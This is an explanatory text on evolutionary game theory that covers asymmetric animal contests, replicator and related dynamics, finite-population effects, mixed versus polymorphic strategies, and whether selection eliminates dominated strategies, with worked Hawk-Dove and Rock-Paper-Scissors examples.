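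The reverse rule, under which owners give way to latecomers, is just as stable. Nothing in the payoffs favours owners, so the model explains why a population might have some convention but not why it has this one. When the roles differ in value or strength, a rule that favours the animal that is weaker or has less to gain can still be an ESS. Maynard Smith and Parker call such a rule "paradoxical". Suppose large animals always give way to small ones. A large mutant that fights gains 4 if it wins and loses 10 if it is injured, so fighting is worthwhile only if it wins more than about 71% of the time. Below that figure the paradoxical rule is stable, but it may not evolve easily. In a waiting contest where owners have more to gain, the common-sense rule can invade a population that ignores roles, but the paradoxical one can't.

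In *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (1980, reprinted 1988), Reinhard Selten found that an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) must be pure if opponents always have different roles. When both know their roles, it must also be a strict Nash equilibrium.

To see why, suppose the incumbent strategy has an equally good alternative in the role of owner. Take a mutant that uses this alternative as owner and copies the incumbents as latecomer. When two mutants meet, only one is the owner, and its opponent behaves like an incumbent latecomer, so the mutant owner does as well as an incumbent owner would. The mutant latecomer also does as well as an incumbent latecomer would against the same owner. Because the new behaviour is never played against itself, the tie-breaker can't rule the mutant out. The moves in a mixed equilibrium all do equally well, so every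 mixed equilibrium has such ties and can't be stable. Geritz (2011), in lecture notes from Helsinki, points out that this is convenient, because finding a mixed ESS and proving that it is one can be difficult in larger games. *Strictness and Evolutionary Stability* (Balkenborg, 1994) extended the result from single strategies to evolutionarily stable sets.

The condition that opponents always have different roles matters, because a stable strategy can involve randomizing when two animals can find themselves in the same role. In one of Maynard Smith and Parker's models, the larger animal always wins a fight, but animals judge relative size correctly only two thirds of the time, so both may think they are the same size. When the loss from injury is 2.5 times the value of the prize, as here, the stable rule is to attack an opponent that looks smaller, retreat from one that looks larger, and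 attack one that looks equal about 4% of the time.

Roles that don't affect the payoffs can help players coordinate, much as a traffic light helps two drivers coordinate without changing what either of them wants. In classical game theory, the result is a correlated equilibrium. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* proves that, in Selten's model, the patterns of behaviour that ESSs produce in such contests are exactly the strict and symmetric correlated equilibria of the game without roles.

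Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, accepted the mathematics of Bourgeois but doubted that it applies to long-lasting territories. Bourgeois is an ESS only if losing a fight lowers fitness by more than winning raises it. Suppose an animal can't breed without a territory and vacant ones are rare. If everyone respects ownership, an animal without a territory will probably never breed, so it has almost nothing to lose by fighting, even if it risks death. Respect for ownership is then no longer stable. Grafen called these animals "desperados". Respect for ownership is more likely to last where territories are short-lived, such as the patches of sunlight that some butterflies occupy, because a loser can soon find another.

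### What the test leaves out

The invasion barrier applies to one kind of mutant at a time. Suppose 1% Hawks and 4% Doves enter a population that plays the 0.4 mixture. The frequency of Hawk play falls to 39%, so Hawks now earn 1.27, the incumbents 1.24 and Doves 1.22. The Hawks do better than the incumbents, even though the mixture is an ESS, because the Doves lower the frequency of Hawk play. Weibull gives an example of this kind and shows that if the mutants' combined share stays below the barrier, at least one type must still do worse than the incumbents.

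The test also assumes a large population. In a small one, a lone mutant can do better than the incumbents just by harming them, because they meet it and it never meets itself. Suppose a group of 11 contains one Hawk and ten incumbents who play the 0.4 mixture, and everyone meets everyone else equally often. The Hawk earns 1.2 from each opponent. The incumbents earn 1.2 from one another but −1.2 from the Hawk, so they average 0.96. The Hawk's advantage is 0.24, but it would be only 0.0024 in a population of 1,001.

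Finally, Maynard Smith and Parker caution that a strategy can be shown to be an ESS only against a specified set of alternatives. The 0.4 mixture resists every other mixture of Hawk and Dove, but Bourgeois, a strategy added to the set later, can invade it.

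## How do strategies spread when nobody chooses them?

The ESS test shows whether a few mutants can spread through a population that already uses one strategy. It doesn't show how a population will change from an arbitrary starting mix, such as 10% Hawks and 90% Doves. Taylor and Jonker published an equation for this in 1978, and Schuster and Sigmund later named it the replicator dynamics.

### From one generation to the next

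Suppose that animals leave offspring in proportion to their fitness, and that offspring use the same strategy as their parent. Then each strategy's share of the population follows a simple rule:

next share = share × fitness ÷ average fitness

If a strategy has a 20% share and its carriers are 10% fitter than average, its share in the next generation is 22%. Fitness here includes the base fitness mentioned earlier. Hawk-Dove requires this base because Hawks earn negative payoffs once they are common, and a strategy can't have a negative share.

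Subtracting the current share from both sides gives the change:

change in share = share × (payoff − average payoff) ÷ average fitness

The base fitness cancels out inside the brackets, since everyone has it, but it is still part of the average fitness. If it is large compared with the payoffs, the shares change only slightly in each generation, and a smooth curve is a good approximation to the series of small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the division by average fitness in its version of the equation. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, points out that in a single population this division affects only the speed of change. Without it, the equation is the usual form of the replicator dynamics:

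rate of change of a share = share × (payoff − average payoff)

With 10% Hawks, a Hawk earns 3.3 and a Dove 1.8, so the average is 0.1 × 3.3 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.95. Hawks earn 1.35 more than the average, so their share grows at a rate of 0.1 × 1.35 = 0.135. After a tenth of a unit of time it is about 11.35%, and the payoffs have to be recalculated because there are now more Hawks.

For any share h of Hawks, the rate is h(1 − h)(2 − 5h). This is positive below 40% and negative above it. Starting from 10%, the share reaches 39% after about 3.4 units of time and then creeps towards 40%. (The unit is arbitrary. If all the payoffs doubled, everything would happen twice as fast.)

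The derivation assumes that each offspring is a copy of a single parent. Hofbauer and Sigmund note in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) that this holds only for very simple organisms. In sexual species, the genes of two parents determine behaviour, which makes the equations more complicated.

### Where a population comes to rest

A population is at a rest point when none of the shares is changing. The rest point is stable if populations that start close enough to it stay close, and it attracts nearby states if they also move towards it. Hofbauer and Sigmund list four results that connect rest points with Nash equilibria:

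- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. All the strategies in use earn the same there, so none of them earns more or less than the average.
- Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise some absent strategy would earn more than the average, and a few individuals using it would multiply.
- If a population starts with every strategy present and settles down to a single state, that state is a Nash equilibrium. A strategy that would do better there could not have been dying out on the way.
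- Every strict Nash equilibrium is stable and attracts nearby states.

None of these implications holds in reverse. An all-Dove population is at rest, because there are no Hawks to multiply, but it is neither stable nor a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium can also be unstable. In the earlier game where only pairs of A-users earn more, "everyone uses B" is a Nash equilibrium, yet A-users spread, very slowly at first because they rarely meet one another. When their share is 1%, it grows at a rate of only about 0.0001.

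Taylor and Jonker proved, leaving aside some borderline games, that a population mix that passes the ESS test attracts nearby states. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund dealt with the borderline games a year later, using the local superiority described earlier. In Hawk-Dove, their proof tracks the quantity h^0.4 × (1 − h)^0.6, which is largest when h is 0.4. Its proportional growth rate is

0.4 × (Hawk payoff − average) + 0.6 × (Dove payoff − average)

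This is the payoff the 0.4 mixture would earn in the current population, minus the population's average payoff. At 10% Hawks, the difference is 0.4 × 1.35 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.45. Local superiority means that the difference is positive everywhere near the ESS, so the quantity keeps rising until the population reaches the ESS. If the ESS uses every strategy in the game, as it does here, the population reaches it from any starting mix that includes every strategy.

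A state that passes the ESS test is stable, but Taylor and Jonker gave an example of a stable state that fails it. The conditions are stricter when two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, play each other. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that a rest point then attracts nearby states only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Selten found a similar result for contests between owners and latecomers.

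### Populations that never settle

In the earlier game of Rock-Paper-Scissors, a population that starts with all three strategies present, but not in equal shares, never reaches the equilibrium of a third each. Suppose it begins with 50% Rock, 25% Paper and 25% Scissors. Paper earns 0.25 on average, Rock 0 and Scissors −0.25, so Paper spreads at the expense of Scissors. As Paper spreads, Rock starts to decline, and later the abundance of Paper favours Scissors. The population passes through 50% Paper, then 50% Scissors, and eventually returns to exactly where it began.

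The population returns to its starting shares because the product of the three shares never changes. The product's proportional growth rate is the sum of the three payoffs minus three times the average payoff, and both are always zero in this game because each win is someone else's loss. The population therefore stays on one closed loop around the equilibrium. Averaged over time, each share approaches its equilibrium value of one third, even though the population is never at equilibrium.

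If a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts, the loops spiral in to the equilibrium. If a loss subtracts more, they spiral outwards, and the population spends longer and longer stretches with almost all its members using one strategy before the next takes over. Games with four strategies can be chaotic. Sandholm's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007) includes one in which approximate knowledge of the population's recent history is not enough to predict which way it will go on its next circuit.

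Cycling can also result from treating generations as separate steps. Taylor and Jonker found that an ESS may then fail to attract nearby states, because the population overshoots it. Suppose a win in Rock-Paper-Scissors is worth 2 and a loss is worth -1. The even mix is now an ESS, and the population spirals in to it under the smooth equation. In the step-by-step version, with a base fitness of 1.5, small disturbances grow. They die out only if the base fitness is above 2, because a higher base fitness makes each step smaller.

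A different equation wouldn't guarantee that the population reaches a Nash equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a proof that covers every rule under which the population always moves towards better replies and small changes in payoffs change its movement only slightly. For each such rule, some games have a single Nash equilibrium that the population fails to reach from many starting points.

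### How individuals switch

When a strategy spreads because people switch to it rather than through births, the modeller has to specify how people switch. Sandholm's framework does this with a revision protocol, a rule that gives the rate at which users of one strategy switch to another, depending on current payoffs and the share of the population using each strategy. Individuals reconsider only occasionally, at random times, and respond to the present situation without forecasting. Sandholm argues that these two assumptions support each other, because ignoring the future is most sensible when everyone else changes slowly.

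In a large population, a strategy's share grows at the rate people switch to it minus the rate they leave it. Three protocols applied to the population with 10% Hawks illustrate this.

Under the first rule, which Helbing (1992) and Schlag (1998) introduced, an individual looks at one randomly chosen member of the population. If that member earns more, the individual copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Doves are 90% of the population, so a tenth of the members they look at are Hawks, who earn 1.5 more. The flow from Dove to Hawk is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.135, and no Hawk copies a Dove. The Hawk share grows at exactly the rate given by the replicator dynamics. The two rates match in every game, because a strategy's gains minus its losses against all the others equal its share times the difference between its payoff and the average.

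Under the second protocol, an individual picks a strategy at random from the full list and compares that strategy's payoff with the population average. If the payoff is higher, the individual adopts the strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Hawk's payoff is 1.35 above the average, and only Doves, who are 90% of the population, can switch to it, so the Hawk share grows at 0.9 × 1.35 = 1.215. This protocol produces the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, which Brown and von Neumann proposed in 1950 for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Nash used a step-by-step version to prove that equilibria exist.

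In the third protocol, an individual also picks a strategy at random from the list, but compares its payoff with that of their current strategy. The Hawk share grows at 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. This protocol produces the Smith dynamics, which M. J. Smith introduced in 1984 to model how drivers change routes.

| Share of Hawks | Growth if people copy the more successful | Growth if they compare with the average | Growth if they compare with their own strategy |
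|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.135 | 1.215 | 1.35 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.24 | −0.36 | −0.6 |
| 100% | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Whether each number is positive, negative or zero matters more than its size, because the size depends on how often people reconsider. All three protocols move a mixed population towards 40% Hawks. They differ in the first and last rows, where one strategy is missing.

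They also differ in how much an individual has to know. An imitator needs to know two payoffs, their own and that of the person they are looking at, but not the list of strategies or the population shares. Common strategies get copied more often because people meet their users more often. The replicator dynamics also result when people know only their own payoff, provided they leave their strategy at a rate that falls linearly as that payoff rises and then copy whoever they happen to meet.

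Comparing a payoff with the average requires information that is much harder to get. Sandholm doubts that people could easily find out what the whole population earns on average unless a planner told them. He classes the information needed for Smith's protocol as weak, like that for imitation, because it involves only two payoffs. That seems a little generous, because one of the two may belong to a strategy that nobody is using, and the individual then has to work out what it would earn without anyone to observe. A driver might get this from a traffic report, but a trader considering an untried way of bargaining probably couldn't find it out so easily.

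This therefore brings back some deliberation, but not much. Sandholm (2009) explains in *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics* that under the classical theory, a commuter must have every possible route in mind and correctly anticipate the delays that other drivers' choices will cause. Smith's driver compares two routes under today's traffic. A driver who always switched to the best route would need to know the current delay on every route, but still wouldn't have to predict anyone's behaviour.

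### Strategies that nobody is using

Imitation can't introduce an absent strategy, because there is nobody to copy it from. In the replicator dynamics, a strategy's share multiplies the whole expression for its growth, so a strategy with zero share has zero growth, however large its payoff would be. A population of imitators that starts with only Doves therefore stays all Doves.

Dynamics that can introduce unused strategies are called innovative. Examples are the Brown–von Neumann–Nash and Smith dynamics. Under either, the population rests only at Nash equilibria, because people will try any strategy that would do better. Sandholm shows that the same can be true of imitators if they sometimes consider a strategy from the modeller's list instead of a neighbour's. In biology, mutation can similarly introduce unused strategies. Even so, the new strategy must already be on the modeller's list.

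Innovative dynamics also behave differently from imitative ones when every strategy is present. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, imitators cycle forever, whereas under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash and Smith dynamics the population settles at one third of each strategy. If a loss subtracts more from the payoff than a win adds, this even mix is unstable under these dynamics too. A drawback of innovation is that strategies can survive even when they always do worse than some alternative.

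Even among imitators, the rule for copying matters. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that if people always copy anyone who earns more, however small the difference, a strategy spreads when its payoff is above the population median, whereas in the replicator dynamics it has to be above the mean. If a few people earn enormous payoffs, a strategy's payoff could be above the median but below the mean.

### Small populations

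The equations so far treat the population as infinitely large. In a finite population, chance partly determines who reproduces or reconsiders next. If the population is large enough, the equations still closely describe almost every run over any fixed period. *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics* adds that in models that proceed in steps, only a small fraction of individuals should revise their strategies at each step. The approximation doesn't extend to an unlimited period, because even very unlikely sequences of chance events eventually happen.

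The standard model of selection in a finite population is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran introduced for genes. At each step, one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member, so the population size stays the same. An individual's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness. Sandholm notes that the same formula can describe imitation, if a person keeps sampling others until they find one successful enough to copy. In a very large population, the Moran process follows the replicator dynamics, though at a different speed.

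Without mutation, a strategy that dies out can't come back, so sooner or later only one is left. Biologists call this fixation. It happens even in Hawk-Dove, where the equation predicts a lasting mix, although in a large population it would take an extremely long time. (If rare errors keep reintroducing lost strategies, the population can go on moving between equilibria, which matters later for predicting where it will spend most of its time.)

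The simplest case is a single mutant whose fitness is always r times that of the other N − 1 individuals. Whenever the number of mutants changes, it is r times as likely to go up by one as to go down by one. The probability that the mutant's descendants take over the whole population is then

(1 − 1/r) ÷ (1 − 1/r^N)

or 1/N if r is exactly 1.

| Mutant's fitness relative to the others | Chance of taking over a population of 100 | Chance of taking over a population of 1,000 |
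|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1.01 | 1.6% | 0.99% |
| 1.00 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.58% | 0.00004% |

In a finite population, a mutant with a 10% advantage dies out about ten times out of eleven, because it starts as a single individual and may be replaced before it reproduces. Under the replicator dynamics, it would always take over. In a population of 100, a mutant with a 1% disadvantage is more than half as likely to take over as one with no advantage or disadvantage, but in a population of 1,000 it has practically no chance.

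Chance can also displace an ESS. In the earlier team-effort game with teams of two, high effort is an ESS with an invasion barrier of 40%. Suppose that only ten people play, everyone meets everyone else equally often, and the base fitness is 10. A single low-effort mutant then takes over with a probability of about 10.05%, slightly more than the 10% it would have if effort didn't affect fitness. The mutant is at a disadvantage at first, but three lucky replacements are enough to bring low effort to four in ten, and from there selection favours it. In a population of 100, it would need about 39 lucky replacements, and its chance of taking over falls to about 0.15%, well below the 1% it would have if effort didn't affect fitness.

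## Is a mixed strategy a fact about individuals or about populations?

"Hawk with probability 0.4" can describe two different populations. In one, every animal plays Hawk at random in 40% of its contests. In the other, 40% of the animals always play Hawk and the rest always play Dove. Biologists call the second kind of population, in which several types persist together, a polymorphism.

An animal that meets a random opponent from a large population faces the same odds whether every animal plays Hawk 40% of the time or 40% of the animals always play Hawk and the rest always play Dove, because only the overall frequency of Hawk play matters. The odds are also the same if half the animals play Hawk 40% of the time, 20% always play Hawk and 30% always play Dove.

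### Why 0.4 and not some other number?

Why a deliberating player would stick to the 0.4 mix was puzzling, since every strategy does equally well against it. This is much less puzzling when each individual's type is fixed, as in Nash's mass-action interpretation, because nobody has to randomize in the right proportions. Frequency dependence brings the share of Hawks back to 40%.

If every animal plays the mixed strategy, selection also keeps the proportion stable, but more weakly, because a mutant that mixes in a different proportion does worse than the others only when it meets another mutant like itself, which is rare.

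In 1973, John Harsanyi gave a rival answer, known as purification, that keeps the deliberating players. He assumed that each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways only that player knows. Suppose each contestant gets a small bonus for playing Hawk, equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1, and knows only their own. In equilibrium, a contestant plays Hawk if the bonus is above about 0.019 and Dove if it is below. Each has a definite reason for their choice, but an opponent who can't see the bonus faces a Hawk about 40.4% of the time. This figure approaches 40% as the range of bonuses shrinks towards zero.

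Both answers attribute the randomness to what an opponent doesn't know. Harsanyi's still assumes that players correctly anticipate how often others will play Hawk, the assumption Mailath found hardest to defend. The population answer avoids that assumption but relies on a process that has had time to bring the strategies' shares into balance.

### A contest of endurance

The same two readings are possible in a game with infinitely many pure strategies. Maynard Smith and Price also analysed contests in which neither animal can injure the other, so the one prepared to go on longer wins. Waiting reduces both animals' fitness equally, and a strategy is the fitness loss m at which an animal gives up. If the prize is worth v and the loser gives up at m, the winner gets v − m and the loser gets −m.

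No fixed limit is stable. Suppose the prize is worth 4 units of fitness and every animal gives up once it has lost 1 unit in the contest. Each animal wins half its contests and gains 1 unit on average, but a mutant that holds on slightly longer always wins and gains 3. The same kind of mutant does better at any higher limit. If the limit is above 2, the animals lose fitness on average, so a mutant that gives up immediately also does better.

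The limits must therefore vary so that none does better than another. An animal that holds on for a small extra cost d gains v if its opponent gives up in that time. Cost and gain balance if the opponent's chance of giving up is d/v, and this must be true at every stage of the contest. This constant rate of giving up produces an exponential distribution, in which the share of animals still willing to continue at cost x is e^(−x/v) and the average limit is v.

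With a prize of 4, half the animals would give up by a cost of 2.8, but 37% would continue past 4 and 2% past 16. Contests usually end well before that, because they stop when the less persistent animal gives up. Each animal's average cost is 2, equal to its average winnings, so its expected gain is zero. Maynard Smith noted in 1974 that this seems absurd if the prize is food and the cost is energy, since the population would burn everything it ate. He answered that the prize is the difference between winning and losing, such as the advantage of a territory over the next best one.

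Every mutant also earns zero against this population, so stability depends on whether incumbents do better against mutants than mutants do against each other. Maynard Smith checked this for mutants with a fixed limit m. The incumbents' advantage is 2v·e^(−m/v) − 3v/2 + m, which has a minimum of about 0.19v when m is about 0.69v.

Maynard Smith and Price left open whether different animals have different fixed limits on how long they persist, or each animal varies from contest to contest. Fixed limits would require many inherited types in the right proportions. A single type that is equally likely to give up at any moment, however long the contest has lasted, would produce the same distribution of giving-up times and seems easier to evolve.

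Maynard Smith cited a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish by Simpson. The contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end. That similarity fits another of his predictions, that animals shouldn't reveal how long they will continue. But contests would vary in length whether each fish randomized or the population contained fish with different fixed strategies, so an observer would have to follow the same fish through many contests to tell which was true.

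### Can selection tell the difference?

In an infinitely large population with random matching, selection determines the overall frequency of Hawk play but not the combination of individual strategies that produces it. *Evolutionary games* (2018) shows that every mixed strategy present at the start of a Hawk-Dove game remains in the population indefinitely.

Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, asked when selection does distinguish between variation within individuals and variation between them. They began with fluctuating selection. Suppose that one behaviour multiplies an animal's descendants by 4 in wet years and by a quarter in dry years, and another does the reverse. If wet and dry years alternate, a lineage that always uses one behaviour returns to its original size every two years. A lineage whose members each choose between the two with equal probability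 grows by an average factor of 2.125 each year, so it more than quadruples in two years.

Mixers have a similar but smaller advantage in Hawk-Dove. They earn more than the population average whenever the frequency of Hawk play differs from 40%, so any disturbance helps them a little. This seems to imply that they eventually take over.

Mixers don't always take over, because chance can also eliminate them. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers, 2026) analyses a finite population that starts with equal numbers of Hawks, Doves and mixers, in a game where the equilibrium is 50% Hawk play. Its formula gives the mixers slightly more than a one-in-two chance of taking over, compared with one in three by luck alone. A larger population doesn't improve these odds, because it reduces the random losses of mixers and the disturbances that benefit them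 to the same degree. This explains why mixers in Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith's earlier simulations were favoured but never certain to win, however large the population.

If mutation keeps reintroducing all three types, Nunn and colleagues expect mixers to dominate in the long run, because a lone mixer can take over a population of Hawks and Doves much more easily than the reverse. The outcome can differ if other mixtures are possible. One of their simulations had three types that played Hawk 10%, 30% and 90% of the time. The 30% type died out, although it was closest to the equilibrium. The other two were on opposite sides of the equilibrium, and such a pair can coexist for a time that grows exponentially with population size.

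In simulations, Orzack and Hines (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, found that finite populations settle on a single mixed strategy much less often than earlier work reported. How likely they were to do so depended on the population's size, the kind of competition and the initial strategies. Hawk-Dove alone therefore gives little reason to expect a population whose members all play the same mixed strategy rather than one whose members play different strategies.

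### When opponents are not random strangers

The two readings also give different odds of meeting a Hawk in a small population, because no animal can meet itself. If four of ten animals are Hawks, a Hawk has three Hawks among its nine possible opponents and a Dove has four. Hawks then earn 1.67 on average and Doves 1.11. They earn the same only when there are five Hawks. In general, equal earnings require the number of Hawks to be 40% of the population plus one. The extra Hawk matters among ten animals but hardly matters among a thousand.

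In other games, a small population may be unable to reproduce the mixed equilibrium. The team-effort game has a mixed equilibrium in which each member of a pair chooses high effort with probability 0.6. But if six people in a group of ten choose high effort and four choose low, any one of them would do better by switching. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) proves that, in two-player games with two strategies each, a mixed equilibrium has a counterpart in finite populations exactly when it is neutrally stable.

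Relatives make a larger difference. Suppose a quarter of an animal's opponents are relatives with the same inherited strategy and the rest are random. If the types are fixed, Hawks and Doves do equally well when only about 7% of the population are Hawks. If everyone is a mixer, the stable probability of playing Hawk is 24%. The figures differ because two related Hawks always fight, whereas two related mixers randomize separately and so usually avoid a fight.

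If the same partners meet repeatedly, an animal that remembers its partner's last move and does the opposite would earn 2.4 per contest against fixed types, twice what everyone else earns, because it plays Hawk against Doves and Dove against Hawks. Against mixers it would earn only the usual 1.2, because their last move doesn't predict their next.

All these comparisons assume that a mixer's payoff is the weighted average of what Hawk and Dove earn. That assumption fails, and specialists have an advantage, if practice makes an animal better at one behaviour or if each behaviour needs its own equipment. It also fails if doing more of the same thing brings diminishing returns, but then mixers have the advantage.

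### Stable states that are not stable strategies

For a population of fixed types, stability is defined by an evolutionarily stable state, a mix of types that selection restores after a small disturbance. Bernhard Thomas compared such states with evolutionarily stable strategies (ESSs) in a 1984 paper. *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that if genes can produce only pure Hawks and pure Doves, no strategy available to an individual is an ESS, even though the population has a stable state. Biologists have often used ESS for both the strategy and the state, which is harmless in games with two strategies because the two tests agree in those games.

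With three strategies they can disagree. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, gave this example:

| Payoff to the strategy on the left | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 3 |

All three strategies earn 2.46 when A, B and C are in the ratio 15:11:9. Suppose a few newcomers arrive who use A and B in the ratio 18:17 and never use C. Against residents, they do as well as the residents do. Against newcomers, they average 2.26 while residents average 2.24, so the 15:11:9 mix fails the ESS test.

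The outcome depends on whether each newcomer mixes A and B or always uses one of them. If some always use A and the others always use B, the B-users earn 3.06 against newcomers and the A-users only 1.51. B then spreads and A declines, so the newcomers lose the 18:17 ratio that gave them their advantage, and the population spirals back to 15:11:9. Taylor and Jonker observed that the newcomers could keep their advantage only if B-users transferred some of their fitness to A-users. An individual that randomizes does this automatically, because its gains from B and its losses from A affect the same offspring. If residents and newcomers are all mixers, each group with its own ratio, the newcomers take over.

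*Population Dynamics from Game Theory* (Zeeman, 1980) gives a game in which the contrast is sharper. An even mix of three fixed types is stable, but so is a population in which everyone uses the first strategy. If a few extra users of the first strategy join the even mix, they gain a slight advantage. But they also help the third strategy spread, which soon removes the advantage, and the even mix returns. If the residents are instead all mixers who use each strategy a third of the time, no separate third type can spread. The users of the first strategy earn 0 against one another, while a mixer averages −1.33 against them, so the newcomers replace the mixers completely.

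Cressman and Apaloo (2016) report in *Evolutionary Game Theory* that an average mix of behaviour is stable for every combination of pure and mixed types that produces it if and only if the mix is an ESS. A mix that isn't an ESS may still be stable, but only if individuals can't inherit certain ways of randomizing.

### Digger wasps

Females of the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus* nest in burrows that they stock with katydids (relatives of crickets). Usually a wasp digs her own burrow, but sometimes two wasps occupy the same one. They fight whenever they meet, and only one lays an egg there. Jane Brockmann followed individually marked wasps, including 73 in Michigan and 33 in New Hampshire.

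*Evolutionarily stable nesting strategy in a digger wasp* (Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins, 1979) tested two models against field records from two populations. In the first, some wasps start burrows and others join them, and the founders benefit from being joined. The data clearly contradicted this. In the second, wasps either dig a burrow or enter an existing one. Diggers often abandon burrows that become temporarily unsuitable, so an enterer may get one without the work of digging. But enterers can't tell an abandoned burrow from an occupied one, so two wasps sometimes end up sharing, as an unfortunate by-product. Entering becomes less successful as it becomes more common, because more wasps compete for the abandoned burrows, and at equilibrium digging and entering should be equally successful.

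The second model's quantitative predictions fitted one population well but failed in the other. Brockmann and Dawkins (1979), in *Joint Nesting in a Digger Wasp as an Evolutionarily Stable Preadaptation to Social Life*, treated the shared burrows as a possible starting point for social life, even though wasps sharing a burrow don't cooperate.

Digging and entering could be equally successful whether each wasp always did the same thing or individuals mixed the two. The evidence for mixing is that the same wasp may dig on one occasion and enter on another. Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins therefore tried replacing the word "strategy" with "decision", meaning the moment when an animal commits future time to a course of action.

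A wasp that sometimes digs a burrow and sometimes enters an existing one isn't necessarily randomizing, however. She might enter whenever she finds a suitable burrow and dig otherwise, which would be a pure conditional strategy. In his 1982 book, Maynard Smith separated true mixed strategies, whose actions are equally successful, from conditional strategies in which some animals settle for a less successful action because they can't do better. The equal success of digging and entering in one population counts against entering being a poor substitute for digging, but it doesn't prove that a wasp chooses at random.

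## Does selection produce what a rational player would choose?

If selection removes whatever does badly, the survivors may behave as if they had worked out the best thing to do, even if none of them can reason. Economists made this argument about firms long before evolutionary game theory existed. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road it is can predict where travellers will still be driving the next day, although none of them chose it for its petrol stations. Similarly, firms that make a profit stay in business and get copied, whether they planned well or were lucky.

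In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman argued that economists may treat firms as if they calculated how to maximize their returns, because a firm that didn't come close to maximizing them would probably not last. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which grow as if each were seeking the most sunlight.

Alchian's version is safer. It requires only that survivors make a profit, and the winners are only the best of what somebody happened to try. Mark Schaffer pointed out in 1989 that Friedman's version also has a problem when firms affect one another's profits. Suppose two firms have no costs and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. If each produces 4, each earns 16 and neither can earn more by changing its output alone. If one firm produces 6 instead, its profit falls to 12, but its rival's falls to 8. The rival can then maximize its profit by cutting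 its output to 3, but it earns only 9 while the firm producing 6 earns 18, so the profit-maximizer closes if selection removes the less profitable firm.

Whether selection produces rational behavior depends partly on what "rational" means. Viossat (2011) suggests that the most basic requirement is never to use a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some other strategy no matter what the other players do.

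### Where selection agrees with reason

Cooperation is strictly dominated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that the replicator dynamics eliminate every strictly dominated strategy if all strategies are present at the start.

The proof for a strategy dominated by another pure strategy takes only a few lines. The ratio of two strategies' shares grows at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs, because the population average cancels out. Defectors always earn at least 1 more than cooperators, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of at least 2.7 in each unit of time. A population that starts with 99% cooperators has less than 0.5% after ten units. (The average payoff meanwhile falls from about 3 to about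 1, so "rational" doesn't mean good for anybody.)

Samuelson and Zhang extended the result in 1992 to any imitation process in which strategies with higher payoffs have higher percentage growth rates. This condition doesn't always eliminate a strategy that is dominated by a mixture. Suppose strategies A and B take turns earning 4 and 0, while C always earns 1.5. An even mixture of A and B always earns 2, so it dominates C. But if growth depends on the square root of the payoff, the square roots average 1 for A and B and 1.22 for C, so C gains on both for as long as the alternation lasts. In *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (1996), Hofbauer and Weibull proved that selection eliminates all strictly dominated strategies if, whenever a mixture earns more than a pure strategy, the strategies in the mixture also grow faster on average. They called this property convex monotonicity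 and showed that it is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

### The feeble twin

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that being better informed does not always make individuals less likely to use a dominated strategy. They started from a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which a win scores 1 and a loss scores −2, so that the population keeps cycling. They then added a fourth strategy, Twin, which is dominated by Scissors because it behaves exactly like Scissors but scores slightly less against every opponent.

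Suppose Twin earns 0.1 less than Scissors, and Paper is common while Twin is rare. The table compares imitation with the Smith dynamics, in which people compare their own strategy with any other on the list.

| Strategy | Share | Payoff | Growth under imitation | Growth under the Smith dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 10% | −1.2 | −0.097 | −0.420 |
| Paper | 70% | −0.3 | −0.048 | −0.960 |
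| Scissors | 19% | 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.731 |
| Twin | 1% | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.649 |

Under imitation, few players adopt Twin because few already use it. Under the Smith dynamics, players are as likely to consider Twin as any other strategy. A Paper user who considers it sees a payoff of 0.4 instead of −0.3 and may well switch without comparing it with Scissors. Twin therefore gains almost as many users as Scissors does, although it started with one-nineteenth as many.

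Later, Rock becomes common and people abandon both Scissors and Twin. The only consistent reason to leave Twin in particular is that Scissors does better, but users who happen to compare the two switch slowly because the difference in payoff is small. Before everyone has left Twin, Paper becomes common again and Twin gains new users. Twin's survival depends on this cycling, because if the population settled down, the payoffs would stop changing and people would eventually leave Twin for good.

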